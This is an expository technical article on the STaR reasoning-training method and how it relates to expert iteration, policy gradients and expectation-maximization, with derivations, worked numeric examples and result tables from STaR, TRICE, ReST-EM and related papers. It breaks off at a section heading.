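# Eric Zelikman's STaR as reinforcement learning: expert iteration, policy gradient and expectation-maximization

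## What does STaR do, and what does it take from expert iteration?

STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is a method for training a language model to reason in writing before it answers. The model writes out its reasoning on a large set of questions, and a program keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer. Training the model on that reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely, and the process is then repeated. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed STaR because worked reasoning is expensive to collect, while large sets of questions with answers but no reasoning already exist.

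Eric Zelikman, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman worked at Stanford University at the time, and Yuhuai (Tony) Wu worked at both Stanford and Google Research. Wu later co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and led its reasoning team until February 2026, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Zelikman also worked at xAI. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* lists Zelikman and Goodman among the five founders of the startup Humans&.

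Zelikman and his coauthors named expert iteration, a method from game-playing programs, as an inspiration for STaR. They also argued in one paragraph that STaR's loop approximates a policy gradient, and later researchers have derived much the same loop as expectation-maximization. These accounts share a small vocabulary.

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sampling means drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the reply is complete. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible reply to a question $x$. In STaR, a reply consists of a rationale $r$ (the step-by-step reasoning) and a final answer $y$. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on its own behavior, a policy is a rule that gives each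 possible action a probability in each situation. Here the question is the situation, the reply is the action, and the model is the policy, written $\pi(r, y \mid x)$.

The reward is the score for a reply. In STaR, it is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if not, regardless of the reasoning. The model's average reward on a question therefore equals its success rate. If 30 of every 100 sampled replies are correct, both are 0.3.

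Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, adjusting its parameters so that the log-probability of those texts goes up. For a set $D$ of kept questions, rationales and answers, the quantity to minimize is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,r,y)\in D} \log \pi(r, y \mid x).$$

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) identifies this as the standard supervised objective, the one a developer would use if people had written the rationales. The reward does not appear in the formula because STaR has already used it to choose the examples in $D$.

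### The algorithm

STaR starts from a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with correct answers, and a handful of worked examples with rationales. It used ten examples for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a super market, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding them, so the answer is (b). When a new question follows such examples (a "few-shot prompt"), the model tends to follow the pattern and reason before answering.

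Each round then has four steps:

1. The current model writes one rationale and one answer for every question. Zelikman and colleagues used a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling, so that the model gives something close to its single most probable reply.

2. A program compares the answers with the key and discards every rationale that led to a wrong one. This is filtering.

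3. On the failed questions the model gets a second attempt with the correct answer in view, which the authors call rationalization. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, the program keeps it but deletes the hint from the question.

4. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on both sets of rationales together. The result becomes the current model for the next round.

Suppose the grape question had been a training question instead of a prompt example, and the model had answered "fruit basket". STaR would discard the rationale that led to that answer. It would then ask the question again with "CORRECT" next to the grocery cart option, and the model might now write a sensible rationale for it. The resulting training example would pair that rationale with the question without the hint, as if the model had written it unaided.

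Step 4 returns to the original model every time to avoid overfitting. Each improved model contributes only a better training set to the next round. The first round used 40 training steps, each later round used 20% more than the one before, and the loop ran until accuracy levelled off.

Zelikman and colleagues got worse models when they replaced rationalization with sampling several rationales per question at a higher temperature. Such sampling should give more questions at least one correct answer, but at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 more replies reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working gradually became meaningless.

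### The results of 2022

The experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with rationales, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
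| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR's best result came within a point of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR used fewer training questions than the fine-tuned models it was compared with, because it drops questions that the model never answers correctly. It trained on 86.7% of the questions with rationalization and 69.7% without.

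Some of the gain depends on keeping the few-shot prompt in place during fine-tuning as well as sampling, as the version that scored 68.8% did. Without the prompt during fine-tuning, the plain loop reached 60.9%, barely above training on answers alone, and the version with rationalization reached 69.9%. On GSM8K, the gain from rationalization is too small to rely on. The 0.6-point gap is about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and the run with rationalization also had 12 extra rounds.

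The loop can start only if the first model already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not bootstrap itself even on arithmetic. When answers are easy to guess, however, bad reasoning can pass the filter. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and one time in five on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. In one example from the paper, the model was asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home, and it wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". The answer is correct, so the rationale earns a reward of 1 and counts as a good example.

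Despite such cases, rationales improved overall. In an analysis they called preliminary, Zelikman and his coauthors showed 20 crowdworkers rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher.

*EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and describes it as an "accuracy-first" approach that often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

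### Expert iteration

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides. The method's apprentice is a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability in a single quick pass. It is a policy in the sense above, with the position as the situation and the move as the action. The expert is a tree search, a program that explores many possible continuations, follows the promising ones further, and chooses a move based on the results. The search is slow, but its move is usually better than the network's first guess.

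Training alternates between the expert and the apprentice. The expert searches many positions and records its moves, and the apprentice learns to imitate them, starting from scratch each time. The search then uses the new apprentice to choose which continuations to explore. This makes the search stronger, so the next apprentice has better moves to imitate. Anthony, Tian and Barber also describe an optional value function, which estimates the reward a player can expect from a given position and lets the search judge that position without playing the game to its end.

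Zelikman and colleagues compare STaR to expert iteration because filtering by the final answer "can be seen as expert feedback". They add that their "expert" is fixed and that they don't train a separate value function. STaR takes imitation and repetition unchanged from expert iteration, along with retraining from the same starting point each time.

The larger departure from expert iteration is that STaR's expert, the answer key, is fixed. Tree search finds moves that the network would not have chosen, whereas the answer key can only accept or reject what the model has already written, and this check does not improve from round to round. The analogy is closer if the model and the check together count as the expert, since the rationales that pass are better on average than the model's raw output, and the pair improves as the model does. Even then, the expert is better than the model only because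 it filters the model's output.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) had taken an intermediate approach shortly before. Its language model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In each round the model searched for proofs of about 25,000 theorems, and the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on the successful searches. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Lean provides a fixed check, as STaR's answer key does, but a stricter one, because it covers the whole argument. Unlike STaR, the method also searched through possible proof steps. Each attempt allowed 512 expansions with eight candidate steps apiece, and an estimate of the remaining proof length guided the choice of what to expand.

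The *STaR* paper lists a "separate value function" model among the requirements that keep this approach out of many domains. That slightly overstates the difference, because Polu and colleagues had the same network produce the value estimate as one extra token to avoid a separate component. A successor to STaR also uses value-like judgments. V-STaR, as described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), trains a verifier alongside the model and learns from the incorrect solutions that STaR throws away.

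Whether STaR is expert iteration depends on the definition. Polu and colleagues describe expert iteration broadly, as repeatedly training a model on its own earlier samples, and *Lean-STaR* (2024) uses the term for fine-tuning on sampled proofs that Lean accepts. STaR easily fits this usage, but it lacks the search component in the 2017 definition.

### What is lost without search

A question that the model gets wrong yields no training example. If a random sample has a 0.05 chance of producing a usable rationale for a question, twenty samples would produce at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, and a well-guided search might do better. STaR takes a single low-temperature reply, so if that reply is wrong, the question stays out of the training set until training on other questions happens to change it. Zelikman and colleagues found that, for this reason, the loop without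 rationalization eventually stops solving new training questions, and they added rationalization to address this.

Polu and colleagues addressed the same problem by supplying theorems of varied difficulty, so that success on easier ones would bring harder ones within reach. STaR without rationalization can progress in a similar way when a task's problems range gradually from easy to hard. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, the model did poorly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. The comparison is imperfect because the run with rationalization also began with 300 training steps instead of 40. Still, hints don't require problems graded by difficulty, and few tasks are graded as neatly as addition.

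The hint does not guarantee that the reasoning leads to the answer. In some experiments, Zelikman and his coauthors left a few hints in the training data so that the model would not lose its ability to use them. In one question, a man named Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then answered "train station". The filter kept this rationale because the answer matched the key.

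## In what sense is filtering by correct answers a policy gradient?

A policy-gradient method estimates how expected reward changes with the model's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to increase it. Zelikman and colleagues call STaR "an approximation to an RL-style policy gradient objective" and support this with two equations. The equations show only that, if the replies are random samples from the model being trained, the first step of fine-tuning on the correct ones is exactly a policy-gradient step. The STaR experiments depart from that case in four ways.

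### The derivation

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y^*$ for the correct answer to question $x$. The expected accuracy on that question is the total probability of all correct replies:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{r,y} \pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*] = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]$ is STaR's 0/1 reward. The paper's first equation adds this quantity up over the dataset.

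The reward for a given reply is fixed, so the parameters affect $J$ only through the probabilities:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{r,y} \mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla \pi_\theta(r,y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every text the model might write. Sampling can estimate it, but only if each term carries the factor $\pi_\theta$ that turns a sum into an average over samples. Calculus supplies that factor. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting gives the second equation:

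$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make this reply more probable. To estimate the gradient, a program samples $N$ replies, multiplies each one's term by its reward, and averages the results. A wrong reply contributes zero, so the program can discard it before computing its term, as STaR's filter does.

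The replies that pass the filter form the training set $D$, and the estimate becomes $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{D}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The ordinary fine-tuning loss has the same gradient with the sign reversed and $|D|$ in place of $N$. Gradient descent on the loss therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent on estimated accuracy. At the same learning rate, the accuracy step is $|D|/N$ times as long, where $|D|/N$ is the fraction of samples that were correct.

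This holds only if the samples are drawn at random from $\pi_\theta$ and the gradient is taken at the same $\theta$ with the same prompt. When the few-shot examples are present during sampling but absent during fine-tuning, as in some of the CommonsenseQA runs, the two distributions already differ at the first step.

### An example with three rationales

Suppose a model can write only three rationales for some question. The first has probability 0.5 and leads to a wrong answer. The other two have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and lead to the right answer, so the success rate is 0.5. The model stores one score per rationale and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the results.

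For a softmax, the derivative of the success rate with respect to a rationale's score is its probability times its reward minus the success rate:

| Rationale | Probability | Reward | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.15 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.10 |

The wrong rationale's score falls even though the model never trains on that rationale. Probabilities must sum to 1, so making the correct rationales more probable makes the wrong one less probable. If we add these gradients to the scores once, the success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

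### Greedy decoding

The first approximation Zelikman and colleagues name is greedy decoding, the limiting case of low-temperature sampling. It reduces the variance of the estimate, or how much it changes from one set of samples to another, but they acknowledge that it also results in "potentially biased exploration of rationales".

In the three-rationale example, greedy decoding always picks the most probable rationale, which is wrong. The filter discards it, leaving nothing to train on. The greedy estimate of the gradient is therefore always zero, even though the exact gradient is far from zero.

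Training on the greedy reply alone gives a biased gradient even when that reply is correct. Swapping the first two probabilities gives one correct rationale 0.5, the wrong one 0.3 and the other correct one 0.2. The exact gradient then raises the scores of both correct rationales, by 0.15 and 0.06, while training on the greedy reply alone changes them by +0.5 and −0.2. The second correct rationale loses probability only because it was not the most probable reply.

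### Many steps on one batch

The other approximation named in the paper is taking many gradient steps on the same samples. After the first step, the model is no longer the one that generated them, so the equations above no longer describe the later steps. By the thirtieth round on GSM8K, STaR was taking 7,912 steps per round.

Zelikman and colleagues compare this to "some policy gradient algorithms" and cite proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also reuses its samples. However, PPO limits its updates in a way that STaR does not. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO tracks the ratio between a reply's current probability and its probability when sampled. Once a good reply's ratio passes a set limit, its gradient becomes zero.

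In the three-rationale case with random samples, long training makes the model match the filtered data, which contains the correct rationales in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4, and the wrong one disappears. Le Roux and colleagues, who name STaR as a method of this type, point out that training on correct replies alone is stable because its objective has an upper limit. But this training also keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the samples, which restricts progress until the next round of sampling.

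### Retraining from the original model

STaR also restarts training from the original model in every round, a third departure from the policy gradient that the paper does not list among its approximations. From the second round on, even the first training step therefore uses samples from a different policy than the one being trained.

Suppose the first round has changed the three probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Training the original model on random samples from this better one gives an average first step of −0.40, +0.26 and +0.14. The exact gradient is −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10 at the original model and −0.16, +0.10 and +0.06 at the better one. The step has the same signs as both gradients, so it still helps, but it is not a multiple of either.

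### Rationalization and the missing weight

Rationalization departs further from the equations, because the model sees the hint when it writes these rationales but not when it trains on them. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that rationalization "could be framed as an off-policy estimate" of expected accuracy, meaning an estimate from samples that a different policy produced.

Such an estimate needs a correction. Write $\mu$ for whatever distribution produced the samples, here the model with the hint. Then

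$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)}{\mu(r,y\mid x)}\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)\right],$$

provided that $\mu$ can produce every correct reply that $\pi_\theta$ can. The fraction is the importance weight, which scales down replies that $\mu$ writes more often than the model would. If a rationale has probability 0.5 with the hint and 0.01 without it, its weight is 0.02. STaR leaves the fraction out and trains on the rationale at full strength, fifty times what the policy gradient prescribes.

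Rationalization is useful partly because it omits the weights. A correctly weighted estimate would almost ignore rationales the model could not have found by itself. The weights are also hard to use. A reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few such samples can outweigh all the others. Le Roux and colleagues deliberately omit the weight for correct replies so that a model quickly learns good replies it rarely writes, though they use a capped weight for wrong ones. This is a reasonable defense of STaR as a training method, but it means giving up the claim that rationalization follows the gradient of expected accuracy.

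### A lower bound on accuracy

The best later defense of taking many steps on old samples comes from Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They show that such training maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. Their argument begins with importance weighting, now applied to accuracy instead of its gradient:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\right].$$

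For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Putting the weight $\pi_\theta/\mu$ in place of $u$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\Big(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\Big)\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\right].$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta$ on the right-hand side depends on the parameters, so raising that side means raising the log-probability of the correct samples, which is the same as fine-tuning on the filtered data. The paper's main text drops the constant terms. This doesn't affect training, but it makes the inequality trivial, because the remaining average log-probability is at most zero and accuracy is at least zero.

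With the constants in place, the two sides are equal when the model is the sampler. Nicolas Le Roux had already derived a more general form in *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016), which notes that the policy gradient reappears at this point. Further away, the bound loosens. With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the sampler, it takes these values:

| Model's probabilities (wrong, right, right) | Success rate | Lower bound |
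|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the sampler) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.41, 0.36, 0.23 (after one gradient step) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.4 (filtered data fully learned) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 (one right rationale dominates) | 0.99 | 0.26 |

If training starts at the sampler and raises the bound, the model must end with a higher success rate than the sampler had, however many steps training takes. But the model in the last row has nearly perfect accuracy and a worse value of the bound than the untrained model, because the bound is high only when the model keeps the sampler's mix of correct rationales.

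Qin and Springenberg assume that training starts from the model that generated the samples (the sampler), which is true of STaR only in its first round. In the retraining example above, the sampler's success rate is 0.80, while the bound at the original model is 0.42. Fine-tuning has to raise the bound above 0.80 before the guarantee implies any improvement on the previous round. Greedy decoding and rationalization weaken the argument in a similar way. The inequality still holds, but the samples come from a distribution that the model doesn't match even at the start.

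### Weighting the old samples

Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted fine-tuning, multiplies each kept sample's training signal by $q/\mu$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the model in training, so samples that have become more probable since training began count for more. The bound gets tighter as $q$ gets closer to the current model, and if the two are equal, the update is again the exact policy gradient. This brings back the earlier instability, so the method clips or smooths the weights.

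They illustrate the difference between ordinary and weighted fine-tuning with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays off half the time and the right one always does. If the data come from pulling each equally often, a third of the successful pulls are on the left, so ordinary fine-tuning learns to pull left a third of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time. The weighted version learns to pull right every time. In STaR, a given reply to a question is always right or always wrong, so the nearest equivalent to the left lever is a habit such as guessing. A habit that succeeds on half the questions produces many correct examples, so filtering alone won't remove it.

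Qin and Springenberg's language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the weighted version scored 66.7%, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. A different model had written the traces, and its probabilities were unavailable, so they used their own starting model as a stand-in for $\mu$. The result is therefore encouraging for the weighting as a heuristic but weak evidence for the theory. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found that the method behaved much like its own proposal during training but performed worse in the end.

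Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show how a tighter bound can lead to a worse model. They analyze a related method that weights examples by the model's own probability for them. With 10,000 training examples, it scored 27.8% on mathematics, compared with 16.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions it scored 29.2%, below both ordinary fine-tuning (33.4%) and the untrained model (31.4%). They attribute this to a feedback loop in which examples that are already probable under the model receive ever more weight. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the medical score to 42.0%.

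### What RL-STaR proves

The lower bound covers a single round. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the whole loop and proves that expected accuracy never falls from one round to the next and converges to its maximum, while rationales with wrong steps vanish from the training data.

The proof concerns a simplified STaR with random sampling and no rationalization. Every rationale has the same number of steps, and every step has the same number of possible states, exactly one of which is correct. The model must start out better than chance at every step, or at chance on one step and better on all the others. Each step it generates depends only on the previous one, and after each round of training the model matches the statistics of the filtered data perfectly.

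In the smallest case, a rationale has two steps with two options each, and the model chooses correctly 60% of the time at each step. It reaches the right answer with two correct choices (probability 0.36) or with two errors that cancel (0.16), so its accuracy is 52%. Of the rationales that pass the filter, 69% (0.36/0.52) have two correct steps, and this becomes the new rate of correct choices at each step. Accuracy then rises to 57%, 72%, 93% and 99.7% over four rounds.

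Chang and colleagues also trained small language models under conditions designed to match their assumptions. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves, though it usually rose faster. They argue that convergence theorems for policy gradients could not have established their result, because those theorems concern expected reward and don't guarantee anything about intermediate steps.

That extra guarantee requires each step to depend only on the previous one. In real language models, each step can also depend on the question and everything written since, and Chang and colleagues show in a two-step example that this lets errors survive. The model can learn to give the right answer to each question whatever the middle step was, and every rationale then passes the filter, including those with wrong steps. Expected accuracy is then 1 and its gradient is zero, so an exact policy gradient would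 also leave the wrong steps in place.

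## How do TRICE and ReST-EM turn STaR into expectation-maximization?

Expectation-maximization (EM) fits a statistical model when part of the data is missing. The E-step uses the current model to infer what the missing part might have been, the M-step refits the model to the completed data, and the two steps repeat. STaR starts from questions and answers without rationales, so the rationale can serve as the missing part, or "hidden variable".

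Zelikman and colleagues came close to this description in 2022. Just before their policy-gradient equations, they call the language model a "discrete latent variable model", which first samples a hidden rationale and then an answer. But the equations maximize expected accuracy, which is not the usual objective for such a model. Two groups at Google completed the connection to EM in 2023. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues started from latent-variable statistics and developed TRICE in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, while Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues started from reinforcement learning and developed ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data*.

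### The posterior over rationales

The usual objective for a hidden-variable model is the marginal log-likelihood. "Marginal" means adding up the probability of the correct answer over every rationale that might precede it. For one question, that total is the success rate,

$$p = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r, y^* \mid x),$$

and the objective is $\log p$, averaged over questions. The identity behind the policy gradient, $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, also gives the gradient here:

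$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \sum_r \frac{\pi_\theta(r,y^*\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y^*\mid x).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is $\pi_\theta(r \mid x, y^*)$, the probability of a rationale given that the reply ends in the correct answer. This distribution is the posterior over rationales, so

$$\nabla \log p = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^*)}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,y^*\mid x)\big].$$

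To follow this gradient, a program samples rationales from the posterior and takes a fine-tuning step on them. It can sample from the posterior exactly by drawing random rationales and keeping those with the correct final answer, which statisticians call rejection sampling. In the earlier example, the wrong rationale had probability 0.5 and the two correct ones had 0.3 and 0.2. The posterior probabilities are therefore 0, 0.6 and 0.4, the same proportions that remain after this filtering.

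The gradient on the three scores is −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. This is twice the accuracy gradient, because $\nabla \log p$ is the accuracy gradient divided by the success rate, which is 0.5. Dividing by the success rate changes only the step size when there is one question, but across several questions it changes how much each question counts.

EM goes further than one gradient step. For any distribution $q$ over correct rationales,

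$$\log p \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r,y^*\mid x)}{q(r)}\right],$$

with equality when $q$ is the posterior. The E-step sets $q$ to the current posterior, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then holds $q$ fixed and trains the model to raise the right-hand side, so $\log p$ must rise at least as much. In the example, a complete M-step gives the model probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and $\log p$ rises from $\log 0.5$ to 0.

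Two of STaR's departures from the policy gradient are therefore normal in EM. An M-step takes many steps on one batch, as STaR does. Retraining from the original model also does no harm if training reaches the best fit from any starting point, though real runs usually stop before that. Greedy decoding and rationalization are still approximations, but in EM they approximate the E-step.

### The optimality variable

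Building on 1997 work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, Singh and colleagues reach the same objective by introducing a binary "optimality variable" $O$ rather than treating the rationale as missing data. The probability that $O = 1$ for a given reply is proportional to a non-decreasing function of its reward, and training maximizes the log-probability of observing $O = 1$.

With a 0/1 reward, the simplest choice is to let that probability equal the reward. A correct reply then always has $O = 1$ and a wrong one never does, so

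$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_{r,y} \pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*] = \log p.$$

ReST-EM also maximizes the marginal log-likelihood. Its E-step multiplies each reply's probability by its reward and rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior over rationales. The practical algorithm skips the rescaling, so questions with more correct samples have more weight in training.

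Sampling exactly from the posterior can take many attempts. A model with success rate $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one correct reply, or 20 attempts when $p = 0.05$. STaR, TRICE and ReST-EM differ mainly in how they avoid making so many attempts.

### TRICE: one stored rationale per question

TRICE keeps one rationale in memory for each training question. Whenever a question comes up, the current model samples a new rationale at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The new rationale replaces the stored one only if it ends in the correct answer. TRICE then takes a gradient step on the stored rationales, skipping any question that doesn't have a correct rationale yet.

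This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a target distribution through repeated random updates. A question with a success rate of 0.05 gets a new rationale about once every 20 visits. Between replacements, the stored rationale comes from an older version of the model. The resulting error is small if the model changes slowly or answers most questions correctly.

TRICE can also learn from wrong samples through a control variate, a term that averages zero but cancels some of the noise in the gradient estimate. It subtracts $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ for the newly sampled rationale from each question's gradient, where $\beta$ is the success rate estimated from the other questions in the batch. With $\beta = 0.9$, a correct new rationale counts for 0.1 of its normal weight. If the new rationale is wrong, training raises the probability of the stored rationale at full weight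 and lowers the probability of the wrong one at a weight of 0.9. The noise in the gradient goes to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training questions.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They kept its weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a sequence of vectors placed before each question. The table gives percent accuracy with greedy decoding on BIG-Bench Hard, averaged over 27 reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K.

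| | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers alone | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Training on human-written rationales | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four samples per question | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE with control variate, started from supplied rationales | 76.7 | 77.7 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR, rejection sampling and the first two versions of TRICE started with the same kind of prompt, made of the model's own rationales that happened to reach the correct answer. The comparison is therefore fair in this respect, and TRICE with the control variate beat STaR on 24 of the 27 tasks. The starting prompt mattered a great deal on some tasks. On multistep arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% when started with the model's own rationales and 59% when started with those supplied with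 the benchmark.

On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues label only the last version of TRICE as "not bootstrapped" and do not say whether rejection sampling and STaR started from the model's own rationales or from human-written ones. If rejection sampling started from the model's own, it scored 3.2 points higher than TRICE. If it started from human-written ones, the two were practically tied. Either way, the paper's closing claim that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling does not hold on GSM8K. The result still supports the EM account, since rejection sampling is the more literal E-step, but it gives little reason to prefer a stored rationale. TRICE's advantage on GSM8K was that it reached high training accuracy much sooner, with similar computation per step.

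STaR's low scores probably come from combining greedy decoding with long training on a fixed batch. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training questions. On 19 of the 27 tasks, STaR's final training loss was below 0.01, so the model had nearly memorized one set of rationales. Greedy decoding would then reproduce the same rationales in the next round, leaving nothing new to learn. STaR also found no valid rationale for about 8% of the training questions on BIG-Bench Hard and 20% on GSM8K, compared with just over 1% for TRICE. These results are for STaR adapted to soft prompts, so they don't show how far it would trail TRICE if all the weights were trained.

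### The failed trial of importance weighting

Phan and colleagues first tried another E-step, reweighted wake-sleep, in which a second model, the guide, sees the correct answer and proposes rationales. Both models train on these proposals, weighted by the importance weights that STaR's rationalization leaves out.

In practice, the rationales shrank until they were empty. When the two models disagree, most of the per-token ratios in a weight are below 1, so each extra token tends to lower the weight. Rare proposals with very high weights should offset this, but a small sample seldom contains one. Short rationales therefore get the highest weights, and both models learn to write even shorter ones.

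Careful tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but then the guide learned to copy the main model's reasoning and add the correct answer at the end. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The guide's reasoning led to a profit of −$10,000, but it gave the answer as 70,000, which is correct. In one run, the guide differed from the main model by about 0.6 nats (a unit of information) before the answer section and by about 42.5 nats within it, so almost all the hint's influence was on the answer rather than the reasoning.

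Other papers train the sampler differently. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample from the posterior and then fine-tunes on its samples. *BRiTE* (ICML 2025) uses reinforcement learning to approximate the posterior and reports consistent gains on GSM8K and on the competition problems in MATH.

### ReST-EM: many samples and full retraining

ReST-EM is simpler than TRICE and closer to STaR. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to every problem in MATH, or 64 to every problem in the introductory part of APPS, a programming benchmark. A program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer or pass the tests, up to 10 per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. Singh and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on these solutions, as in STaR, but without rationalization.

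The sampling temperature is 0.7, and each token must be among the 40 most probable. Both settings favor more probable replies, so the kept solutions follow the posterior only approximately, but they cover far more of it than a single greedy reply would.

On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for the smaller PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a coding model, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written and model-written solutions to about 5,000 MATH questions, using one solution per question. The model learned more from its own solutions, perhaps because they were closer to what it would normally write. TRICE's results on GSM8K also suggest that model-written solutions are better for training.

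Singh and colleagues tested whether repeating rounds helps by running a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. PaLM 2-L reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Under EM, extra rounds should help because each one samples from a better model's posterior. But three rounds beat the single large round by only 1.6 points, and the experiments were too expensive to repeat. In a separate test, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training questions rose from 2,000 to 4,000, which suggests that results vary somewhat by chance from run to run.

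On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH. The EM guarantee covers only the likelihood of the training answers, so it allows test accuracy to fall. Continuing from the previous round's model, instead of retraining from the original, worked about as well on APPS but clearly worse on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

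### The dispute over temperature and hints

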